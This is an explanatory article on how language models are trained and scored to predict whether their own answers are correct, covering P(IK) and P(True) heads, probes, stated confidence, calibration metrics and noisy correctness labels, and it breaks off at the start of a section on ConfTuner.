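# Training language models to predict whether they will be right

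## What a trained confidence estimate is and how it is scored

A confidence estimate for a language model is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so users want a way to tell which answers to check. A user can get an estimate without any training by asking the model how sure it is, or by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree. To train an estimator, researchers ask the model thousands of questions, grade the answers, and fit a predictor to the grades. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used this method, and later work adopted much of its vocabulary.

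### What a language model computes

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer recomputes that vector based on the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. The network uses the last hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

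To write text, the system draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how adventurous the draw is, because the system divides every logit by $\tau$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* shows the effect of temperature using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The most likely next word, "all", has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. So at temperature 1, a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and whether it "can answer" is a matter of degree.

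Training sets the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources because it keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 65,536 numbers to learn.

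A probe changes none of the model's weights. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a hidden state $h$ from the frozen model and returns

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only $w$ and $b$.

### Two things to predict

Kadavath and colleagues distinguished two kinds of confidence. P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before anyone has seen an answer. P(True) is the chance that a particular proposed answer is correct.

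P(IK) and P(True) have different ideal values when some of a model's sampled answers are right and others are wrong. Suppose a model answers a question 30 times at temperature 1 and gets it right 20 times. The ideal P(IK) is 20/30, or 0.67, while the ideal P(True) for each answer is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction as "response" calibration, for a single answer, and "capability" calibration, for the model's expected accuracy on the question. In the paper's experiments, among questions on which one sampled answer was wrong, the model's expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.

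The choice of prediction target matters in practice. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the chance that the model Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem at least once in 64 attempts. A perfect oracle for whether one sampled answer was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154 on this task, while an ordinary, imperfect probe trained on expected accuracy had an error of 0.013.

P(IK) is a success rate, which is only a stand-in for knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks integers at random.

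Training for either target needs a correctness label, which is the grade given to the model's own answer. Graders make mistakes. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) had a human check 200 automatic grades. The human disagreed with five, all of them correct maths answers that the software had marked wrong because of their formatting. An estimator trained on such labels would learn, to a small extent, to predict formatting problems as well as wrong answers.

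### Head, probe and words

A model can give the estimate in three ways. One is a confidence head, an output layer that sits beside the next-token layer and gives a single probability. Its arithmetic can be identical to a probe's, but a probe is trained on the hidden states of a frozen model, whereas Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model together with the head, so the hidden states could change to suit the new task. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the information was present before training, while a successful head trained this way may rely on information that the fine-tuning added.

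The third channel is stated confidence, where the model writes a number such as "70%" as text. Any channel can be used with any target. Kadavath and colleagues also tried P(IK) in words, asking the model how confident it was that it could answer a question, but continued with the head when early experiments showed no major gains. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) elicits P(True) in words by showing the model a question and its full response and prompting it for a score from 0 to 100. The same paper also measures P(True) without a written number, using the probability the model assigns to "True" when choosing between true and false.

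Asking a model to state its confidence works even on closed models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot see, but the answers are sensitive to phrasing. Ghosh and colleagues asked five models of the Qwen2.5 family (open models from the Chinese company Alibaba) for confidence in several formats. Of 15,000 replies on a scale from 0 to 100, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and the numbers barely correlated (0.13 on a rank scale from −1 to 1) with the models' replies when choosing among five verbal labels.

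### Ten questions, three scores

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and three estimators each assign every answer a probability of being right. The constant estimator assigns 0.6 to every answer. The two-level estimator assigns 0.8 to five answers and 0.4 to the other five. The inflated estimator assigns 0.95 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one.

| Question | Outcome | Constant | Two-level | Inflated |
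|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

**Calibration** is agreement between the probabilities and the observed frequencies: of the answers given 80%, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. One sorts the $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

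$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The constant estimator has one bin, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0. The two-level estimator gave 0.8 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.4 to five answers, two of them right, so its ECE is also 0. The inflated estimator gave 0.95 to six answers, all right (a gap of 0.05), and 0.85 to four answers, all wrong (a gap of 0.85), so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

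**Discrimination** is the ability to score right answers above wrong ones, whatever the actual values of the scores. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The constant estimator ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. The two-level estimator scores the right answer higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores it lower in 2, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The inflated estimator scores the right answer higher in all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 1, the maximum.

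The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, so lower is better.

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Two-level | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Inflated | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives no reason to check one answer before another. The inflated estimator ranks the answers perfectly, but anyone who took its 0.85 at face value would be wrong every time. Its Brier score is worse than the constant estimator's.

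I would not treat those two failures as equally serious, and neither should a reader: -

 miscalibration is curable and a lack of discrimination is not. Given some graded answers of the same kind, one can learn that this estimator's 0.95 means 1 and its 0.85 means 0, and rescale accordingly. No rescaling can draw information out of a constant. Kadavath and colleagues found a real case of the cure in models fine-tuned on human preferences, whose probabilities looked badly off until a single temperature adjustment, the same for three different tests, largely repaired them.

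Both failures occur in practice. A forecasting model examined in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) had nearly the same AUROC (about 0.76) whether the estimate came from a probe or from its stated confidence, but the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, against 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite failure on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.5, even after calibration. Its Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147.

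The Brier score catches this because it is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. If the true chance is $p$ and the estimator reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the first term vanishes only at $q = p$. That property is also why some researchers use such scores as training rewards. The second term is noise that no estimator can remove. For the question that a model solves on 20 runs out of 30, it is 0.22. Yang and colleagues prove the same identity over whole datasets: scoring a P(IK) estimate against single graded answers adds exactly the variance of the outcomes, on average, to its score against the true success rate. The addition is the same for every estimator, so their expected order does not change.

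ECE, by contrast, can favour a forecaster who misreports probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event has an expected ECE of at least 1/3, while one who always answers 0.5 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Ghosh and colleagues got 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten on the same probe outputs.

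The Brier score also has a weakness, because it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the quality of its confidence estimates. If a model gets one question in twenty right, a constant estimate of 0.05 scores 0.0475, which is close to the perfect score of 0 even though the estimate can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues warn of this for their own results on hard maths problems. Reports of a Brier score should therefore include the score of a constant estimate equal to the model's accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

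### Item difficulty

All three scores compare an estimate with one model's results. None of them shows where the estimate came from, and for that one needs a measure of the questions themselves. Item difficulty is the share of a population of answerers, human or machine, who get a question wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, write it for a set $M$ of reference models as

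$$\hat{D}_M(p) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \mathbf{1}[\,m \text{ answers } p \text{ incorrectly}\,]$$

where $p$ now stands for a problem. When they compare difficulty with the confidence of one model, they leave that model out of $M$, so that its own errors cannot leak into the measure. The number depends on who is in the population. With eight language models as the reference, difficulty correlated only moderately with human difficulty labels on two sets of competition maths problems, at 0.35 and 0.54.

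A model can get a hard question right or an easy one wrong. In one example from Bao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B correctly solved a problem that three quarters of the reference models had missed. Across many questions, however, a model tends to do worse on harder ones, which makes a trained estimate hard to interpret.

Suppose that, in the ten-question example, 20% of other models miss each of questions 1 to 5 and 60% miss each of questions 6 to 10. One minus the difficulty then gives a confidence of 0.8 for the first five and 0.4 for the rest. These are the two-level estimator's values, so the ECE is again 0 and the AUROC 0.71, though the estimate uses no information about the model. Only questions 5, 6 and 7 could show whether an estimator has information about this particular model. One that does would give low confidence on 5, which the model missed although most models get it right, and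 high confidence on 6 and 7, which it solved although most models fail.

Kadavath and colleagues claim that P(IK) is a question about the model, but concede in a footnote that the training might teach how hard a question is in general. A head trained on a model's own successes and failures might learn something about that model, such as which facts it can recall. It might also learn which questions most answerers get wrong, which a head built on a different model could learn just as well.

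## Training a head or probe to predict correctness

The usual way to train a confidence estimator is to have a model answer many questions, grade its answers, and train a predictor on the grades. This method goes back to the P(IK) head that Kadavath and colleagues built in 2022. They added it to four of Anthropic's language models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion weights, and trained it first on TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia questions. Researchers have since used the same method with different models and graders, and have changed which part of the network training adjusts.

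### The P(IK) recipe

The researchers first showed the model ten other trivia questions with their answers, so that it would copy the format, then asked the question and drew 30 answers at temperature 1. The format mattered because a program graded each answer by comparing its text with the reference answer.

Each graded answer became one training example, made up of the prompt with the question and a label, "I know" or "I don't know". The example did not contain the answer itself. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training set held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know". These copies contradict one another, but together they express a fraction. Under the cross-entropy loss, which charges a predictor the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, a prediction of $p$ for this question costs

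$$L(p) = -20 \ln p - 10 \ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 20/30$. So the loss pushes the head's prediction towards the model's success rate, even though each label is only yes or no.

The head gives a score at every position in the text, but Kadavath and colleagues computed the loss only at the last token of the question, the first point at which the network has processed the whole question, and read the score there when testing. A new head starts with untrained weights, so its scores are not useful until it is trained. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the head, at a third of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) used in pretraining. They computed each adjustment from 7,680 examples, or 256 questions' worth, because the contradictory labels made smaller batches too noisy.

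The labels came from the model before this fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model predicts whether the original model will be right.

On TriviaQA questions held out from training, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. For both scores, the researchers labeled a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right, and as unknown otherwise. The large model's head was also very well calibrated on these questions, while the smallest models had larger calibration errors.

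Kadavath and colleagues then trained a head on four tasks at once and tested it on new questions from the same tasks. Its AUROC was 0.873 on trivia, 0.853 on guessing the missing last word of a passage, 0.881 on writing short Python functions and 0.987 on arithmetic. The arithmetic score is less impressive than it looks, because it is easy to tell which problems are harder. Their examples include 36 plus 32 and 7,781 minus 5,071, and a language model of 2022 was more likely to get the second one wrong.

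The researchers tried training the model to give its confidence in words, as a multiple of 10%. They hoped this would help on kinds of question absent from training, because a model that replies in words can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They dropped this version because they saw no early gains. The head could also conveniently give a score at any token, but they still thought the version in words was worth returning to.

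### Three designs on the same data

Kadavath and colleagues did not compare their fully fine-tuned head with a probe on the frozen model, so we can't tell from their results how much the fine-tuning contributed. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues made that comparison in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models: LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion.

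Their target was the correctness of one particular answer, P(True) in the terms used here. The model answered each question once, always taking the most likely next token, and a grader marked the answer. The predictor then received the question together with the answer. They tried three designs:

| | Probe | Head with trained features | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the estimate comes from | Small network on the last layer's hidden state | Same small network on the hidden state | Probability of the token that stands for "yes" |
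| What training changes | The small network only | The small network and a LoRA correction to the model | A LoRA correction to the model |
| What it starts from | An untrained output layer | An untrained output layer | The model's existing ability to answer questions |
| Weights needed in use | One model plus a tiny add-on | The original model and an adjusted copy | The original model and an adjusted copy |

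The middle design is closest to the P(IK) head, but Kadavath and colleagues trained every weight, while Kapoor and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA. The yes/no design needs no new output layer. It appends a question asking whether the answer is correct and trains the model so that the probabilities of the two replies match the grades.

Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 public benchmarks. They tested on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the answer options. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple choice but fell short on open-ended questions, where good performance required training the model's features and the yes/no wording helped further. They concluded that frozen features are typically not enough for estimates that generalize well.

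Kapoor and colleagues found that the probability of the answer's text, an untrained signal that takes little compute, also generally failed to predict correctness on open-ended questions and did not improve as the models got better. A multiple-choice reply is a single letter, so its probability gives some indication of the model's preference between the options. With a free answer, the probability is split among all the phrasings of the same idea, so a correct answer can have a low probability.

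Training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. The researchers tried training sets as small as 200 answers and found that about 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler baselines, and that the gains shrank after about 5,000. Each full training run took one to three GPU-days, so for an organisation with its own questions, the expensive part may well be finding someone who can grade a thousand answers in a specialised field.

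Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning can damage what the model already does well. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the answer text. On average across the six models, the penalty lowered ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It therefore mostly improved calibration and had little effect on how well the model ranked answers.

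### Judging the answer or recognising the topic

Kapoor and colleagues asked how so few examples could be enough. They compared the problem to predicting the mistakes of a friend who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English could recognise each language by its sound and consult a list of how often she makes mistakes in it, or could learn the languages and notice the mistakes directly. A confidence estimator could likewise learn which topics tend to produce wrong answers, or learn to check the answer.

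To separate the two, the researchers kept the correctness labels from the model's real answers but replaced the answers with incorrect options. The answer text then had no bearing on the label, so the estimator could learn only from the question. It performed about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, and much worse than the same yes/no design trained on them.

The estimator with the better result judged the answer as well as the question. The probe also had access to the answer but did no better than an estimator that could learn only from the question, though equal scores don't prove that the two used the same information. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text, also matched the probe. These results suggest that a decent AUROC from a frozen model need not reflect anything specific to that model.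 Kapoor and colleagues found further support for this by using one model to judge another's answers.

### What recent heads and probes cost and achieve

Recent work has mostly returned to small linear predictors on frozen models. The head in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) is a logistic regression on the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the question and answer. The researchers chose a linear predictor so that they could credit its success to the hidden state rather than to a complex classifier. The head uses the same forward pass that produces the token probabilities, so it adds almost no computation.

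Its loss gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer, by multiplying the loss on right answers by $w$, the ratio of wrong to right answers in the training data. This is a common remedy for lopsided data, but it changes what the output means. If the true chance of a right answer is $p$, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, $w$ is 0.25, and an answer with a true 0.8 chance of being correct gets a score of 0.5. Ranking answers by $q$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p$, because $q$ rises whenever $p$ does. But getting a probability requires converting the score back with $p = q/(q + w(1-q))$ or recalibrating it on fresh answers.

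Yang and colleagues built a modern counterpart of P(IK). Their probe predicts the model's success rate from the question alone, using hidden states at the question's last token, averaged over all layers. Running it takes less compute than generating one token. They found that a two-layer network did no better than a linear one, and that a single 20-gigabyte GPU could train and run the probes.

Making the labels takes the most compute. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each training question, but ten were enough. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the Brier score against the true success rate (lower is better) was 0.086 with ten samples per question and 0.103 with a hundred. Agreement among 20 sampled answers, which needs no training but requires generating 20 full answers per question, scored 0.141.

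Their results for Qwen3-8B vary a lot across datasets. The table adds a column, not in the paper, for $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's average accuracy. Lower scores are better, and always guessing $a$ scores at most $a(1-a)$, so a probe that scores higher than this must be worse than guessing the average. The last column is the rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the true success rates.

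| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst possible Brier score of a constant guess | Probe's Brier score | Probe's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.4% | 0.239 | 0.116 | 0.64 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.1% | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.6% | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.41 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 83.0% | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.71 |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 21.0% | 0.166 | 0.058 | 0.57 |
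| MMLU (exam questions) | 79.4% | 0.164 | 0.099 | 0.47 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49.7% | 0.250 | 0.157 | −0.01 |

The SimpleQA probe has one of the best Brier scores in the table because the model's accuracy is very low, but it barely ranks the questions. The GPQA probe doesn't rank its questions either. This may be partly because GPQA had only 348 training questions, but a probe trained on the same questions for another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, reached a rank correlation of 0.40.

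When the training and test questions come from the same dataset, probes reach about the same AUROC as the original P(IK) head. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), logistic regression on hidden states averaged 0.868 across models and datasets. A probe on attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine how much weight earlier tokens receive, averaged 0.867. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the attention probe reached 0.879, compared with 0.864 for Kadavath and colleagues. The models and test protocols differ, so these two figures do not show that the newer method is better, but they do suggest that a model of 8 billion weights and a probe that needs little compute can now do what took 52 billion fine-tuned weights in 2022.

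These results seem to conflict with the finding that frozen features fall short. The most likely explanation is that the probes were tested differently. Kapoor and colleagues trained on 16 benchmarks and tested on a seventeenth, while the 2026 figures come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe may work well on questions like those it was trained on and still do worse than fine-tuning on others. Kapoor and colleagues' probe also read only the last layer, while Yang and colleagues got their best validation results by averaging over all the layers.

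A trained estimator also has to beat alternatives that take little compute, and some of them are strong. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), a score computed from the first token of the answer had the highest AUROC of six signals in five of six combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.002 of the best in the sixth. The score needs one pass and no training.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested a probe on longer reasoning, using the hidden states at each step of a written solution. Adding the probe's score to a baseline built from the text raised the AUROC by only 0.034 to 0.041. The gain was statistically reliable, but most of what the probe could detect was already visible in the text. In a version that split the data by solution, so that solutions to the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets, the probe's AUROC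 was 0.82 before controls and about 0.73 after.

### What the label measures

Both kinds of estimator depend on graded answers, and the grades can be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues graded trivia by comparing strings. Kapoor and colleagues compared this kind of grading with human grading on open-ended answers in five MMLU subjects. String matching, which searched the model's reply for the reference answer, gave accuracies that differed from the human graders' by 16.8 percentage points on average. Grading with the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the difference to 8.7 points, and GPT-4 cut it to 4.5. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for its speed and price, although it did worse than string matching on anatomy and maths. These figures compare overall accuracies, in which a wrongly passed answer cancels a wrongly failed one, so the share of wrong labels could be higher.

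Labelling a question as known when more than half of the sampled answers are right adds more noise. If a model's true success rate on a question is exactly 50%, it will get more than 15 of 30 answers right in about 43% of attempts at labelling. The label is then close to chance, and no head could predict it reliably. The cut-off is also arbitrary. Kadavath and colleagues sometimes lowered it to a quarter for school maths problems, few of which had a success rate above one half.

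The choice of temperature seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues cut the temperature to a half and a quarter of its recommended value on three datasets, and average accuracy barely changed. On TriviaQA and MMLU, the ranking of questions by success rate also stayed similar, with rank correlations of at least 0.85. The ranking was less stable on GSM8K, where the correlation fell to 0.64 for gpt-oss-20b, which gets almost all of those problems right, so their success rates differ little.

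Even with perfect grading and unlimited samples, a success rate is not the same as knowledge. In the composite number example, it overstates what the model knows. A model guessing at random would get about 22 "I know" labels out of 30 samples, even if it had no idea what a composite number is. Any question with many acceptable answers has this problem to some degree.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, documented the opposite error, in which a model holds information that it almost never produces. They defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, with a set $\Omega$ of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and a scoring method $S$, the degree of knowledge is

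$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\,]$$

This is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. The result depends on the score $S$, and the researchers compared two kinds. External scores, including P(True), use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state for a question and a candidate answer.

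The researchers tested three open models with at most 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model grade them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. They trained the probe on separate questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing the right answer with a wrong one to the same question. Because both answers in a pair were to the same question, the probe could not use the question's difficulty to tell them apart.

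The probe ranked answers better than every external score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 samples was right. The share fell to 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

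One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The probe scored both Volvo answers above all four wrong candidates, with 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.024 for "BMW". If someone had built a P(IK) label for this question from 30 samples, there would have been about a 70% chance that none of them was "Volvo", and the training set would then have held 30 copies of the question labeled "I don't know".

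Whether Gemma knew the answer depends on what counts as knowing. Picking a name out of a list is easier than recalling it, for people and apparently for language models, and the ranking definition tests only the first ability. Even the probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. Gekhman and colleagues also note that they did not check whether the models knew related facts, and that one grading error can decide whether a question counts as perfectly known. The extra information was also hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

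The success rate is still a reasonable target for deciding which answers to check. A user who will see one answer needs to know how often such answers are right, and a fact that the model never produces doesn't help them. But the success rate is a weaker measure of whether the model knows the answer, as the "I know" in P(IK) implies, because a head that predicts success perfectly would still give a low score to the Volvo question and a high score to the composite number question.

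The choice of label also affects what a predictor can learn about the model. With one success rate per question, the head can only learn to tell questions apart, which it may do by learning how difficult they are. Labels on individual answers also let it learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

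## Training a model to state its confidence in words

The choice of label matters just as much when a model writes its confidence as text. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, to state its confidence after each answer. They believed they were the first to get calibrated confidence in words from a language model. In one version the model wrote a percentage, and in another it chose one of five words. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words running from "lowest" to "highest".

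### Labels for types of question

Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem that a program generates and grades. They divided each kind into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format, because those features affect how often GPT-3 gets the answer right. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's strengths in it differ so much from people's that a model that copied how confident humans sound would do badly.

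The training problems used addition and subtraction. One test set had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number smaller than 100, and the other used multiplication and division. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on the questions with many answers, so a model that kept its usual level of confidence from training would greatly underestimate its accuracy on those questions.

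Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 random questions from each sub-task and used the share it got right as the confidence label for all 100. The training target was therefore GPT-3's average accuracy on a type of question, not whether the particular answer was correct. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly answers "57,400" to the question "What is 57368 rounded to the nearest 100?", but the label is 19%. They acknowledge that this method could also give "10 × 10 = 100" a low label, because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications.

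This limits what the training could teach. Right and wrong answers in the same sub-task have the same label, so a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5 within every sub-task. It could separate right answers from wrong ones only by distinguishing easy sub-tasks from hard ones. The labels are specific to GPT-3, but they would fit in a table with about 100 rows, one per sub-task.

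The results on new kinds of question were mixed. The table gives Brier scores. The constant guess is the single number that worked best on the training problems.

| Source of the confidence | Questions with many answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to state a percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Fine-tuned to answer "True" or "False" about each answer | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of GPT-3's answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
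| Constant guess | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated percentage was clearly best on the first set but no better than a constant on the second. For the true-or-false version, the researchers labeled each individual answer by whether it was correct and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. This version did well on multiplication and division but failed to adjust to the easier questions with many answers.

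Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had learned only surface rules, such as giving less confidence to questions with longer numbers, by fitting a logistic regression to the number of digits, the operator and the number format. The regression scored 0.297 on the questions with many answers, against 0.290 for the stated confidence, and 0.177 against 0.127 on multiplication and division. I put little weight on the first gap, since the stated-confidence model's own scores differ from those in the table above by much more. The regression was also a weak baseline, because the operator was one of its three features and it had seen no multiplication or division in training.

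With 50 labelled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the model fine-tuned on about 10,000. This is better evidence that GPT-3 already had information relevant to its confidence. Fifty examples can't cover much of CalibratedMath, so Lin and colleagues tentatively concluded that the examples helped GPT-3 find features it had learned in pretraining. Those features could still just describe how hard a question is.

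### What models state without training

Researchers can also ask a model for a numerical confidence without training it to give one, and the value of training depends on how good that number already is. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, prompted several commercial models from 2025 for a confidence along with each answer on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the Brier score of a constant guess equal to the model's accuracy.

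| Test | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.218 |
| BeyondAIME | o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.738 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| BeyondAIME | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.699 | 0.387 | 0.248 |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.599 | 0.206 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.178 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.783 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
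| SimpleQA | Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.664 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.556 | 0.436 | 0.248 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.762 | 0.058 |

Most of these models rank their answers better than chance, but only OpenAI's two beat the constant guess. GPT-5's confidence on SimpleQA is good by this field's standards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's is barely informative. Wu and colleagues infer that post-training (the training that follows pretraining) can produce well-calibrated confidence, and that only OpenAI's models had it in their comparison. It isn't clear from the scores whether OpenAI trained for this directly or got it as a by-product.

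Small open models do worse, and training them only to answer correctly doesn't help. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.54 on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. After reinforcement learning for correct answers, its AUROC was 0.50, and it stated between 85% and 100% confidence in nearly all its answers.

### A loss over the confidence tokens

Nobody can observe the true probability that a single answer is right, so supervised training on confidence labels needs a substitute. Lin and colleagues used the model's accuracy on similar questions. Later researchers used the agreement among many sampled responses, which takes a lot of computation. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs neither because it trains on whether one answer per question is correct.

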